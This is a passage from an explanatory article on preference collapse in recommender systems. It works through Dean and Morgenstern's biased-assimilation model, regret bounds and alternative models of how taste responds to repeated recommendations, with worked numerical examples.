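# Preference collapse and preference control in recommender systems, and what randomised recommendation can do

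## Recommender systems and the feedback loop between exposure and taste

A recommender system is software that chooses which items a person sees, usually from a prediction of what that person will like or engage with. Video and music services use recommender systems to fill the home page, social networks to order posts, and online shops to suggest products. To make the prediction, the system estimates the person's taste from what they have watched, clicked or rated before.

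Most recommender systems treat a user's tastes as pre-existing and fixed. Since the late 2010s, researchers have studied mathematical models in which each recommendation also changes the tastes it relies on. In several of these models, a user who keeps seeing one kind of content comes to prefer it and loses their original tastes, which is called preference collapse. One proposed remedy is randomised recommendation, which draws each item from a probability distribution instead of always showing the best match. Randomising can preserve a preference, but it can also change or erase one, depending on the probabilities and on how people respond to what they see.

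### Taste as a list of numbers

The usual model stores a list of numbers for each user, the preference vector $p$, and a list of the same length for each item, the item vector $q$. To predict how much the user likes the item, the system multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. This sum is the inner product of $p$ and $q$. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022), the central paper on preference collapse, calls it the user's affinity for the item and illustrates it with film genres.

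Take just two genres, comedy and horror, and a user with the preference vector (0.8, −0.6), who likes comedy and dislikes horror. Three films then score as follows:

- a pure comedy, (1, 0): 0.8 × 1 + (−0.6) × 0 = 0.8
- a horror comedy, (0.6, 0.8): 0.8 × 0.6 + (−0.6) × 0.8 = 0
- a pure horror film, (0, 1): 0.8 × 0 + (−0.6) × 1 = −0.6

These vectors all have length 1, meaning the squares of their entries add up to 1. Dean and Morgenstern adopt this convention so that only a vector's direction matters. The highest possible affinity is then 1, and only a film with exactly the user's mix, (0.8, −0.6), would reach it.

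The system has to infer the user's vector $p$ from their reactions. If it knows the films' vectors, it can do this with ordinary algebra. Suppose the user gives the pure comedy 0.8 and the horror comedy 0. The comedy rating fixes the first entry of $p$ at 0.8. The horror comedy rating then gives 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × $p_2$ = 0, so $p_2$ = −0.6. With many noisy ratings, the system can estimate $p$ by linear regression. If the films' vectors are also unknown, matrix factorisation estimates both sets of vectors at once from many users' ratings. Real vectors have many more than two entries, and the entries have no labels such as "comedy".

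The inner product is still in everyday use. *The Case Against Generation for Retrieval* (2026) describes "two-tower" models as widely used for picking candidates from very large catalogues. In these models, one network turns the user's history into a vector and another turns each item into a vector. In a newer variant, described in *Tokenizing Numerical and Embedding Features for LLM RecSys* (2026), language models produce the vectors, which are still matched by inner product. ByteByteGo's *The Algorithm That Powers Your X (Twitter) Post* explains that the social network X finds posts from accounts a user does not follow by taking the inner product of a user vector, built partly from past engagement, with a vector for each post. X then ranks posts by the predicted probability that the user will engage with them, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, an account of the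 code that X published in January 2026.

### The feedback loop

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, define the feedback loop as one in which people's choices determine the data that train the recommender, and the recommender's output influences their next choices. In the film example, the system shows the comedy, the user watches to the end, and the system raises its estimate of the user's taste for comedy and shows more comedies on the next page. Most of the feedback is implicit. Platforms record purchases, plays and clicks, and few people rate anything. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, say that industry has largely dropped systems built on explicit ratings because they predict behaviour less well.

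*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) models a loop in which both the system's estimate of the user's taste and the taste itself change. After each recommendation, the system updates its vector for the user, and the user's real probability of liking similar things shifts slightly. The user reacts according to the changed taste, and the system fits its vector to that reaction and uses it to choose the next recommendation.

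Standard methods leave out the effect of exposure on taste. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2024) traces this omission to matrix factorisation, which assumes a table with one true rating for every pair of user and item and tries to fill in the blanks. Such a table cannot represent a person who would have rated the same film differently last year. Many neural-network successors make the same assumption. Treating taste as fixed is convenient because it lets engineers pool reactions from different dates as evidence about one quantity.

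If taste changes between ratings, pooling them can give a wrong estimate. Suppose the pure comedy itself shifts the earlier user from (0.8, −0.6) to (0.9, −0.44) before they see the horror comedy. (The vector's length stays 1, so a larger comedy entry means a horror entry closer to zero. The shift is large to make its effect easy to see.) They now rate the horror comedy at 0.6 × 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.44, or about 0.19. The same algebra as before puts the horror entry at about −0.36. The true entry went from −0.6 to −0.44, so the estimate understates the user's dislike of horror both before and after the comedy.

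A second difficulty is defining success, because ratings can rise either when the system finds better films for the user or when the user's tastes move towards the films. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) points out that standard engagement metrics assign no value, good or bad, to a change in preferences. By these metrics, a system that completely replaced someone's tastes would look successful as long as the person stayed engaged.

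Some recommenders allow for changes in taste. Lankireddy and colleagues list versions of matrix factorisation with time-dependent ratings, systems that track a user's interests within a single session, and systems that use reinforcement learning to choose recommendations for their long-term reward. Allowing for change improves prediction, but tracking how a taste drifts does not show how much of the drift the recommendations caused. Lankireddy and colleagues find that this effect remains unclear even for these systems.

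### What people see, what they do and what they want

People often confuse exposure, behaviour and preference when they discuss recommender systems. Suppose a film service fills its home page with horror every October. A user who usually watches comedies sees more horror, which is a change in exposure. They watch two horror films because the page shows little else, which is a change in behaviour. Their preference has probably changed if they start searching for horror on their own, but probably not if they go back to comedies in November.

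Claims about what users prefer are uncertain because nobody observes a preference directly. Carroll and colleagues use separate symbols for the list of items on offer, the item the user picks and the preference behind the pick. A platform records the list and the pick, but the researchers have to assume a rule for how people choose in order to infer the preference. Franklin and colleagues define a preference broadly, as any mental process, conscious or not, that brings about a sense of liking or disliking. Economists commonly infer preferences from choices ("revealed" preferences), while others ask people what they prefer ("stated" preferences). Both methods have problems. People misreport their preferences, and the wording of a question can sway their answers. Franklin and colleagues also cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann that observing people's choices cannot determine both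 what they prefer and how rationally they pursue it without further assumptions. Choices can also shape preferences, since people often do something first and come to like it afterwards.

Barlacchi and colleagues simulated the feedback loop, starting from real Amazon purchases and real listening histories from the music service Last.fm. In each run, simulated users took a set share of their choices from the recommender and made the rest on their own. By the end, individual consumption was sometimes more varied in runs with a larger share of recommended choices. Within any single run, though, each simulated user's consumption grew less varied over time, under every recommender they tried. Narrower consumption alone does not establish preference collapse. This simulation could not show that tastes had narrowed, because it did not represent taste independently and instead derived the rule for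 unaided choices from past consumption and item popularity.

Researchers who model preference collapse avoid the problem by stipulating a true preference vector and a rule for how it changes, then deriving what follows. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* that such rules need a basis in psychology. This is a fair demand, because everything derived from the model depends on the rule.

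### Exploration, exploitation and regret

A recommender that knows little about a user can either exploit, by showing the item with the best predicted score, or explore, by showing an item whose appeal is uncertain to learn how the user responds. Algorithms that manage this trade-off while learning from each response are called bandits, after the slot machine, and news and music services have used them.

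The film example shows why exploration can help. Suppose the system has only shown this user pure comedies and has correctly learned that the comedy entry is 0.8. Since the vector has length 1, the horror entry must be either 0.6 or −0.6. Showing more pure comedies can't reveal which, but showing one horror comedy can, because its affinity is 0.96 if the user likes horror and 0 if they do not.

Regret puts a price on such choices. It is the reward a policy loses, summed over time, compared with the best possible policy:

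$$R(T) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (r_\star - r_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $r_\star$ is the best possible reward and $T$ is the number of steps. Let the reward be affinity, so that $r_\star = 1$, and hold the user's taste fixed. Ten pure comedies lose 0.2 each, for a regret of 2. If the user dislikes horror, one horror comedy followed by nine pure comedies gives a regret of 1 + 1.8 = 2.8, and the extra 0.8 comes from testing whether the user likes horror. If the user does like horror, the first horror comedy reveals that it is a better choice than a pure comedy, and ten horror comedies give a regret of only 0.4.

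Once taste can change, watching an exploratory film may shift the preference the system is trying to measure. Low regret is also no longer clearly good, since the losses shrink if the user drifts towards whatever is recommended. Dean and Morgenstern therefore compute regret for two rewards. One is the user's affinity for the recommended item. The other is the inner product of the user's current and initial preference vectors, which stays at 1 only if taste has not changed. They call the second goal stationary preferences, and a policy can do badly on it while doing very well on affinity.

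### From polarised opinions to collapsed preferences

The geometry behind preference collapse comes from research on political opinion and advertising. In *A Geometric Model of Opinion Polarization*, Hązła, Jin and colleagues (2019) represent each person's opinions on several topics as a vector of length 1, and each campaign message as another. Everybody receives the same messages. A person whose opinions agree with a message on balance (a positive inner product) moves towards it, and a person who disagrees moves away. Psychologists had applied this idea, called biased assimilation, to opinions on a single topic, and Hązła and colleagues extend it to many topics at once.

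In one example from Hązła and colleagues, 500 simulated people start with random opinions on three topics and no opinion on a new product. An advertiser repeats a message that ties the product to one of the topics. After five repetitions, some people like the product and others dislike it. The population has also become more polarised on the original topics, although the advertiser only wanted sales. Hązła and colleagues acknowledge the limits of the rule and note that some research finds that exposure to conflicting views can reduce polarisation.

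Dean and Morgenstern kept the rule but used the vectors to represent tastes and gave each user their own sequence of items. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) had already modelled tastes changing under personalised recommendation in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*. In their model, a user's interest in an item rises with each click and falls when they pass it over, but the items are independent of one another. Kalimeris and colleagues object that a reaction to one item then carries no information about similar items, which most recommenders rely on. With vectors, a push towards one comedy is also a push towards other comedies, and one can ask where in the whole space of tastes a person ends up.

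When all users receive the same messages, the population tends to split into two opposed groups, which is polarisation. If each user instead keeps getting the item closest to their own taste, there may be as many end points as there are items. Everyone who started near a given film converges on that film's vector and loses their original mix of tastes. Dean and Morgenstern named this local loss of variation "mode collapse", and it is called preference collapse here. One viewer may end up with only comedies, another with westerns and a third with war documentaries. All three viewers' preferences have collapsed, but the population has not polarised, so someone who looked only at the spread of tastes across the whole audience could miss the change.

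Two more familiar terms overlap with these. The activist Eli Pariser coined "filter bubble" for the personal selection of information that ranking algorithms assemble for a user. *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the computational literature, describes a filter bubble as an environment in which the range of viewpoints a user meets narrows over time. The term describes exposure, and a person can live in a filter bubble with their tastes intact, so the bubble is at most a cause of preference collapse. "Echo chamber", a term from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, usually describes a densely connected group of like-minded people who mostly hear one another. But Jiang and colleagues use it for a single user whose interest grows or shrinks through repeated exposure, and Kalimeris and colleagues use it in much the same way. An echo chamber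 in this sense is close to preference collapse.

Loose use of terms such as "echo chamber" affects what studies find. Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research*, reviewed 129 studies and found that whether a study detects echo chambers depends heavily on its method. Studies that measure how far like-minded people cluster together in online networks often find them. Studies of what people encounter across all their media, including surveys, tend not to. Neither kind of study measures whether a recommender has changed what someone wants.

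The word "collapse" has other uses. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use "preference collapse" for a flaw in training language models on human judgements, in which the trained model almost ignores minority preferences. *Between-User Collapse Under Popularity-Biased Feedback* (2026) is about recommenders, but it uses "collapse" for a loss of spread among the vectors that represent different users in the system. Those vectors can become more similar while the users themselves remain as different as before.

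## How repeated recommendation collapses a preference

Preference collapse in Dean and Morgenstern's model requires only a rule for how one recommendation changes a preference and a system that keeps recommending the same kind of item.

### The effect of a single recommendation

At each step $t$, the system shows an item $q_t$ to a user with preference vector $p_t$. Both vectors have length 1. The user's affinity for the item, $p_t^\top q_t$, sets the rating they give and also determines how their preference moves. Dean and Morgenstern compute the new preference with an addition and a division:

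$$\tilde{p}_{t+1} = p_t + \eta_t\,(p_t^\top q_t)\,q_t, \qquad p_{t+1} = \frac{\tilde{p}_{t+1}}{\|\tilde{p}_{t+1}\|}$$

The update adds the item's vector to the preference, scaled by the affinity and by the sensitivity $\eta_t$, which sets how far one recommendation moves a preference. The division then rescales the result to length 1.

Take the viewer from the earlier film example, who likes comedy and dislikes horror, with the preference vector (0.8, −0.6). Let the sensitivity be 0.1. The three films then have these effects:

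- The pure comedy, (1, 0), has affinity 0.8. It adds 0.08 to the comedy entry, giving (0.88, −0.6), which rescales to (0.83, −0.56).
- The horror comedy, (0.6, 0.8), has affinity 0 and changes nothing.
- The pure horror film, (0, 1), has affinity −0.6. It takes 0.06 from the horror entry, giving (0.8, −0.66), which rescales to (0.77, −0.64).

The viewer moves towards the film they like and away from the film they dislike, as biased assimilation requires. The pure comedy also makes their dislike of horror slightly milder, although it contains no horror, because of the rescaling. Hązła and colleagues, who introduced the rule for political opinions, justify the fixed length by supposing that everyone has the same "budget of importance" to divide among topics, so strengthening one taste must weaken the others. Much of what follows depends on this assumption, because without rescaling, a run of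 comedies would raise the comedy entry and leave the others unchanged.

The rule also implies that an item and its exact opposite have the same effect on a user. If the comedy lover sees an "anti-comedy", (−1, 0), the affinity is −0.8, the two minus signs cancel, and the comedy entry again rises by 0.08. Hązła and colleagues concede that this may look cynical, but they point to social media experiments in which exposure to opposing opinions made people's beliefs more polarised. Under the rule, showing a user something they dislike also cannot win them over, because each showing deepens the dislike.

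Dean and Morgenstern consider sensitivity that stays constant and sensitivity that falls with time as $\eta_t = \eta/(t+s)$, where $\eta$ and $s$ are whole numbers. A falling sensitivity describes someone whose tastes settle as they see more, so the hundredth film changes their tastes less than the tenth.

The rule is an assumption, though other researchers have made similar ones. Facebook (2021), in a summary of research on recommenders, describes users who slightly increase their preference for recommendations that already suit them and decrease it for the rest. Little evidence shows how large the sensitivity is in practice. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (2024), a position paper that surveys such models, finds that researchers have mostly used them to anticipate or control harms and have given limited attention to measuring real interactions. The value of 0.1 is therefore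 only an illustration, and a count of recommendations in the model cannot be converted into weeks of viewing.

### Convergence on one repeated item

Suppose the system shows the same item $q$ at every step. Items with the same vector are identical in the model, so showing thirty different films with the same vector has the same effect as showing one film thirty times.

Let $x_t = p_t^\top q$ be the affinity at step $t$. The preference $p_t$ is the sum of a part along $q$, of size $x_t$, and a remainder at right angles to it. With constant sensitivity $\eta$, the addition multiplies the part along $q$ by $1+\eta$ and leaves the remainder unchanged. The rescaling then divides both by the same number, so at each step the remainder shrinks by a factor of $1+\eta$ relative to the part along $q$.

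Because the preference has length 1, the squared size of the remainder is $1 - x_t^2$. The squared ratio of the remainder to the part along $q$ is therefore $(1-x_t^2)/x_t^2$, which equals $x_t^{-2} - 1$. This gives the recursion at the centre of Dean and Morgenstern's proof:

$$x_{t+1}^{-2} - 1 = \frac{x_t^{-2} - 1}{(1+\eta)^2}$$

Applying it $t$ times gives

$$x_t^{-2} - 1 = (1+\eta)^{-2t}\left(x_0^{-2} - 1\right)$$

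(Dean and Morgenstern's Proposition 1 gives the exponent as $-t$, but their proof correctly gives $-2t$.) The right-hand side shrinks to zero, so $x_t^2$ tends to 1. The affinity never changes sign, because each step only multiplies it by positive numbers. If the user initially liked the item at all, their affinity therefore tends to 1 and their preference converges to $q$. If they disliked it at all, the limits are −1 and $-q$. If their affinity was exactly zero, their preference doesn't change.

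This also affects a person's other tastes. For example, a viewer might have three interests: westerns at 0.70, documentaries at 0.51 and comedy at 0.50. The system shows them only pure comedies, and the sensitivity is 0.1.

| Comedies shown | Comedy | Westerns | Documentaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 30 | 0.995 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

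Comedy was this viewer's weakest interest, but after thirty comedies it is almost their only one. Their taste for westerns faded even though they never saw one they disliked, because comedy took up a growing share of a fixed total amount of interest.

Comedy overtakes westerns after only four showings. If the system started with comedy by mistake and later checked which genre the viewer liked best, it would find that comedy was now the favourite, so the later data would confirm a prediction that was wrong when the system made it.

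Better prediction would not have prevented the collapse. If the system had correctly identified westerns as the favourite and shown thirty of them, the viewer's interest in comedy and documentaries would still have fallen to about 0.04 each.

Dislike grows in the same way. If a viewer with the same sensitivity starts close to indifferent, with an affinity of −0.05 for comedy, the affinity reaches −0.13 after 10 comedies, −0.32 after 20, −0.66 after 30 and −0.99 after 50. A viewer who starts at +0.05 moves by the same amounts in the opposite direction, so two viewers who were hard to tell apart at the start end up at opposite extremes, with one wanting only comedy and the other unable to stand it.

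A falling sensitivity can slow the collapse without stopping it. Suppose the sensitivity starts at 0.1 and falls as $1/(t+10)$, so that it has halved after ten recommendations. An affinity of 0.50 then rises to 0.76 after 10 recommendations, 0.87 after 20 and 0.92 after 30, and it reaches 0.995 after about 160. The sensitivity falls too slowly here to preserve the original taste. If it halved after every recommendation, the affinity would stop at about 0.57.

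### Why high ratings become easy to reach

If tastes were fixed, showing this viewer 1,000 comedies would produce a regret of 500, because each comedy would have an affinity of 0.5 when the best possible is 1. When tastes follow the model, the viewer's affinity for comedy soon approaches 1, and each further comedy adds very little regret. With a constant sensitivity of 0.1, the regret is 3.4 over the first ten comedies and never exceeds about 4.5, however many more the system recommends.

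Dean and Morgenstern prove that the regret stays below a constant for any item the user initially likes. For an affinity $x_t$ between 0 and 1, the loss $1 - x_t$ is never larger than $x_t^{-2} - 1$, and the recursion shows that the latter shrinks by a fixed factor at each step. Adding up the resulting geometric series gives

$$R(T) \le \frac{(1+\eta)^2}{(1+\eta)^2 - 1}\left(x_0^{-2} - 1\right)$$

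The bound does not depend on the number of recommendations, $T$. For the comedy example it is about 17, which is loose. The same argument applies when the sensitivity falls, because the losses then shrink roughly as $1/t^2$ and the sum of the inverse squares is also finite. On the schedule that starts at 0.1, the total regret for the comedies is about 10.

A better initial match lowers the total regret. Under constant sensitivity, it is about 2.2 if this viewer is shown westerns, their real favourite, and 4.5 if they are shown comedies. But over 1,000 recommendations the average affinity is almost the same, at 0.998 for westerns and 0.996 for comedies. A platform that judged its recommender by average ratings could hardly distinguish a system that served the viewer's favourite genre from one that replaced that preference with another.

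The system can therefore do well with almost no information about the user, as long as it finds one item that they like at least a little. All the items a user likes lie in the half of the sphere centred on their preference vector, which is why Dean and Morgenstern call this task hemisphere identification. They solve it with an explore-then-commit algorithm, which gathers information for a set period and then sticks to one choice.

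Dean and Morgenstern's conference poster gives a simple version for a catalogue that contains some item $q$ and its exact opposite, $-q$:

1. Show $q$ repeatedly for a trial period and add up the ratings, which contain random noise.
2. If the sum is negative, switch to $-q$ for good. Otherwise keep showing $q$.

The trial has to be long enough for the noise to average out. Dean and Morgenstern set its length to $\sigma^2 \log(T)/c^2$, where $\sigma$ measures the noise, $T$ is the total number of recommendations, and $c$ is the absolute value of the user's initial affinity. With $\sigma = 1$ and $c = 0.5$, the trial takes about 28 recommendations out of 1,000, or about 55 out of a million. The expected regret also grows logarithmically with $T$.

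Preference change makes the algorithm's task easier. If the system tries the item $q$ that the user dislikes, each showing moves the user's preference further from $q$ and closer to $-q$, the item that the system will switch to. The ratings also become more extreme during the trial, which makes their sign easier to detect despite the noise.

The general version in the paper requires only two items that point in broadly opposite directions, one the user likes and one they dislike. But only a pair of exact opposites meets this condition for every possible user, and a real catalogue may not contain such a pair.

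Once the algorithm commits, it has learned only whether the user is for or against one item. The vectors in matrix factorisation typically have 20 to 100 entries (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, 2026). Learning the rest of the vector is harder because each item shown to measure a preference also changes it. *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (2026), a tutorial on control theory, gives preference dynamics as an example of a system in which each observation mixes a hidden state with the chosen input. A system that only pursues high ratings has little reason to learn the rest of the vector.

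If people respond as the model assumes, high engagement is therefore weak evidence that a recommender has served the tastes its users arrived with. Kalimeris and colleagues similarly note that a narrowing of interests towards recommended content can increase engagement but also lead to a lack of diversity.

All of this treats engagement as a measure of liking, but De Pasquale and colleagues caution that people sometimes engage with content because it offends or enrages them. If engagement depended on the strength of a reaction and not its direction, the system's task would be even easier. It would not need to find the right hemisphere, because repetition drives both likes and dislikes to their maximum.

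### Many tastes and few end points

The discussion so far has covered one user and one item. A personalised system chooses separately for each user, usually picking the item with the highest affinity. In this model, each showing moves the user directly towards that item, so it remains their best match and the system's first choice. Every user therefore converges on the item that was closest to them at the start.

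Suppose the catalogue contains only the pure comedy, the horror comedy and the pure horror film. A thousand viewers like different mixtures of the two genres, spread evenly between pure comedy and pure horror. Best-match recommendation moves each viewer's taste to the film it started closest to, so the thousand different tastes collapse into three: about 295 viewers end up at the pure comedy, 500 at the horror comedy and 205 at the pure horror film.

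<br>

The catalogue creates boundaries between initial tastes, and each viewer's final preference depends on which side of them the viewer starts. Two viewers on either side of the boundary between the pure comedy and the horror comedy can start with almost identical tastes, with an inner product close to 1, and end up with preferences whose inner product is only 0.6. Two viewers at opposite edges of the horror comedy's region start with an inner product of about 0.7 and end up with identical preferences.

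Dean and Morgenstern observe that this collapse leaves the final preferences less varied than the initial ones whenever there are fewer items than users. With a larger catalogue, these viewers' preferences would have more possible end points and would shift less, but each viewer would still lose their own mixture unless some film matched it exactly.

### Why even the closest item moves a preference

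Dean and Morgenstern test whether a system designer who wants to leave tastes alone can recommend the closest match without doing much harm. Their stationary-preferences goal gives a reward of $p_t^\top p_0$ at each step.

Repeating the closest item fails this test. Under a fixed item $q$ that the user likes, the preference travels along the shortest arc from $p_0$ to $q$ and never turns back. Its inner product with $p_0$ therefore falls at every step. The first recommendation causes some loss, $1 - p_1^\top p_0$, and every later loss is at least as large. Adding them up gives

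$$R(T) \ge (T-1)\left(1 - p_1^\top p_0\right)$$

so the regret grows in proportion to time. In the long run, the loss per step approaches $1 - p_0^\top q$, the gap between the item and a perfect match. A falling sensitivity of the kind Dean and Morgenstern study delays this but does not prevent it, because the preference still travels the whole way to $q$.

The same system can do well on one goal and badly on the other. Suppose the closest item has an initial affinity of 0.9 and the sensitivity is a constant 0.1. Over 1,000 recommendations, the regret for affinity is about 0.6, which is nearly perfect, but the regret for stationary preferences is about 98.

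A user's preferences can change little even when the loss grows in proportion to time. If the closest item had an affinity of 0.99, the long-run loss would be only 0.01 per step, and the user would end up very near where they began. The best-match policy therefore does more damage when the catalogue covers its users' tastes poorly. People with unusual mixtures of tastes, who have no close match, would move the furthest.

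Dean and Morgenstern state their result for every fixed item other than $p_0$, which is slightly too broad. The preference also stays where it is if the item has an affinity of exactly zero or is the exact opposite of $p_0$. Neither item is much use to a recommender, because the user would be indifferent to the first and hate the second.

A system could instead vary the items it shows so that their effects on the preference cancel out. Dynamic programming, a method for planning a sequence of decisions, could in principle find the best order of items for any set number of steps, but Dean and Morgenstern found that the expressions quickly become unwieldy. So they drew each item at random, with probabilities chosen to keep the preference near its starting point.

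## Whether collapse depends on the assumptions about users

The collapse in Dean and Morgenstern's model follows from biased assimilation. Psychologists and economists have described several other ways taste responds to repetition, and not all of them lead to collapse.

### Moving towards whatever appears

Under the attraction rule, a user moves towards every item the system shows, liked or not. Curmei and colleagues model this as a step that covers a fixed share $\eta$ of the distance between the preference and the item:

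$$p_{t+1} = p_t + \eta\,(q_t - p_t)$$

The rule is based on the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like things more as they become familiar. In one advertising experiment that Curmei and colleagues cite, each extra showing raised the attractiveness rating of a product's shape by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale.

If the system repeats one item $q$, the remaining distance shrinks by the same factor at every step:

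$$p_t = q + (1-\eta)^t\,(p_0 - q)$$

If the earlier comedy lover, with the preference vector (0.8, −0.6), sees only pure horror films and $\eta$ = 0.1, their affinity for horror rises from −0.6 to −0.44 after one film, turns positive after five and reaches 0.93 after thirty. Over those thirty films, their affinity for comedy falls from 0.8 to 0.03. Under biased assimilation, their affinity for horror would have fallen to −0.997 after the same thirty films.

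Collapse also follows from the attraction rule, under which recommendations draw users towards the recommended items, and the system doesn't need to find something the user likes first. Attraction brings fans and haters of an item to the same point, rather than to opposite extremes as biased assimilation does. When Curmei and colleagues simulated a recommender that always picks the best match from 1,000 items, the user's preference converged on one item that the system kept recommending. Lankireddy and colleagues also assume attraction, and they find that the long-run result depends heavily on how much the system explores.

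### Boredom

People also tire of things. Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, give each item a fixed base appeal $b$ and a satiation level $s_t$, which rises when the system shows the item and fades when it doesn't. Leaving out random noise, the model is

$$s_t = \delta\,(s_{t-1} + u_{t-1}), \qquad \text{enjoyment} = b - \lambda s_t$$

Here $u_{t-1}$ is 1 if the system showed the item at the previous step and 0 otherwise. The number $\delta$ is the share of satiation that carries over to the next step, and $\lambda$ sets how much satiation reduces enjoyment.

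Suppose a song has a base appeal of 1, and both $\delta$ and $\lambda$ are 0.5. If the system plays it over and over, the listener's enjoyment falls from 1 to 0.75, 0.63 and 0.56, and levels off at 0.5. If the system then plays one other song before returning to it, the enjoyment recovers to 0.75, or to 0.88 after two other songs.

Preference collapse can't happen in this model, because the base appeal never changes. Repeating a song also makes the recommender less likely to choose it again. Liu and colleagues prove that if all items have the same base appeal and the same boredom parameters, the best policy is to play them in rotation. A system that picks whatever the listener would enjoy most at that moment does this without randomisation or planning.

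The listener can still end up hearing only one song. In the example, boredom never lowers a song's appeal by more than 0.5, so if one song's base appeal is more than 0.5 above all the others, a system that always picks the song with the highest current appeal will play that one forever. The listener is bored with it, but would enjoy the other songs as much as ever.

Liu and colleagues assume that users recover completely from boredom, so their model does not address whether long repetition also has a lasting effect. They also track boredom separately for each item, so thirty different comedies would each seem fresh unless the designer treated the genre as one item.

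### A baseline that pulls tastes back

Friedkin–Johnsen models, a standard tool for studying how opinions spread through social networks, assume that people stay attached to their original opinions. At each step, a person's new opinion is a weighted average of the opinions around them and the opinion they started with.

Curmei and colleagues include a similar anchor for tastes. They base it on hedonic adaptation, the tendency of people's happiness to return to a baseline after a change. Adding this pull to the attraction rule gives

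$$p_{t+1} = p_t + \eta\,(q_t - p_t) + \kappa\,(\bar{p} - p_t)$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the baseline preference and $\kappa$ is the strength of the pull towards it. If the system repeats one item, the preference settles where the two pulls balance:

$$p_\infty = \frac{\eta\, q + \kappa\, \bar{p}}{\eta + \kappa}$$

The viewer in the earlier example starts with westerns at 0.70, documentaries at 0.51 and comedy at 0.50, and sees only comedies. If those starting tastes are also the baseline, and the pull toward comedy is as strong as the pull back to the baseline, the viewer ends up with westerns at 0.35, documentaries at about 0.26 and comedy at 0.75. This is a large shift but not a collapse. In their plots, Curmei and colleagues set attraction to 0.1 and adaptation, the pull back to the baseline, to only 0.01. With these values, westerns end up at 0.06, documentaries at 0.05 and comedy at 0.95,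 which is close to what biased assimilation produces after thirty comedies.

An anchor therefore guarantees that some of the original taste survives, but a weak anchor preserves very little. Even a weak anchor makes the change reversible, however. If the recommendations stop influencing the viewer's taste, an anchor of 0.01 closes half the gap to the baseline in about 69 steps.

### Expectations and disappointment

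Another model from Curmei and colleagues draws on operant conditioning, in which people return to what has rewarded them and avoid what has let them down. A film rewards the viewer if it is better than they expected, so the preference moves according to a surprise $e_t$:

$$p_{t+1} = p_t + \eta\,|e_t|\,\big(\mathrm{sgn}(e_t)\,q_t - p_t\big)$$

The surprise is the arctangent of the viewer's current rating minus a weighted average of their past ratings. (The printed formula has the subtraction the other way round, which contradicts the accompanying explanation.) Suppose a viewer expects 0.5 and sees a comedy that they rate 0.8. With $\eta$ = 0.1, their preference moves about 3% of the way towards the comedy. If they expected 0.9, the same comedy would disappoint them and move their preference 1% of the way towards the comedy's exact opposite.

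In the simulations, repetition under this rule leads to cycles. The user's liking grows until their expectations catch up, and then a slightly worse experience disappoints them. Their liking falls, so the next film disappoints them more, until they have almost no preference. Much later, a chance good experience starts the cycle again, possibly with a different kind of content.

The preference never settles on the repeated item, so this is not preference collapse, but nothing restores the original mixture of tastes either. Curmei and colleagues found no evidence of such cycles in the psychological research they reviewed, and they accept that the pattern may reflect a weakness in their model.

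### Tastes that take time to acquire

Biased assimilation does not allow for acquired tastes. Knight's *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* describes an economic model in which listeners enjoy unfamiliar music more with exposure, up to a point, and then tire of it. His example is hip-hop, which took two decades to become the best-selling genre in the United States. He argues that if a recommendation algorithm had tested hip-hop on disco and funk fans in 1978, the algorithm would have dropped the genre because of low engagement before listeners had learned to like it.

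With an inverted U, a listener enjoys a genre equally at two different levels of familiarity. For example, if enjoyment is $4k(1-k)$, where $k$ is familiarity on a scale from 0 to 1, it equals 0.36 both for a genre the listener barely knows ($k$ = 0.1) and for one they have heard far too often ($k$ = 0.9). The listener needs more exposure to the first genre and a rest from the second, but an algorithm that uses only engagement data can't tell the two cases apart.

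Knight studies two ways a platform can fail. The first platform accounts for the effects of familiarity but plans over too short a period. Real platforms usually test changes for weeks or months, while tastes in music can take years to form. The second platform treats engagement as a measure of fixed quality. It plays a good song until listeners tire of it, then uses the lower engagement as evidence that the song was never very good. Its predictions become accurate only because its recommendations keep causing the boredom it predicts.

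Dolan (2026), in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*, reports that this second platform's exploration rate eventually falls to zero. The platform can also get stuck alternating between a good item that users are tired of and a mediocre one, without discovering that users would enjoy the good item again after a break. Knight checked his proofs with 1,000 simulated runs. Moderate errors in the platform's predictions increased users' long-run satisfaction, because they interrupted the recommendation of overplayed items and led the platform to try unfamiliar ones, but very large errors made users worse off.

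In Knight's model, people get bored with repeated content, so their tastes do not converge on it. The harm is that they never acquire tastes they could have had. Dean and Morgenstern's measures would miss this harm because they compare a user's current preference with their initial one. Knight's result is entirely theoretical, and testing it directly would require following listeners for years.

A person may also have a fixed taste but not know it yet. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models a consumer who learns what she likes from experience, while a provider decides which goods or bundles to offer her. If the provider keeps offering the same few goods, she learns little about the alternatives and may keep wrongly believing she would not like them. To an observer, this could look just like preference collapse, but a few good experiences with the alternatives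 could correct her belief.

### Amplification without a fixed budget

Kalimeris and colleagues study whether the loop between a user and a matrix factorisation system can ever reach a stable state. An item's score, $z$, is the inner product of the item's vector and the system's current vector for the user. The system predicts that the user will like the item with probability $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, so a score of zero means 50%.

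The central assumption is about drift. The user's true probability of liking an item, $\pi$, is always a little more extreme than the prediction:

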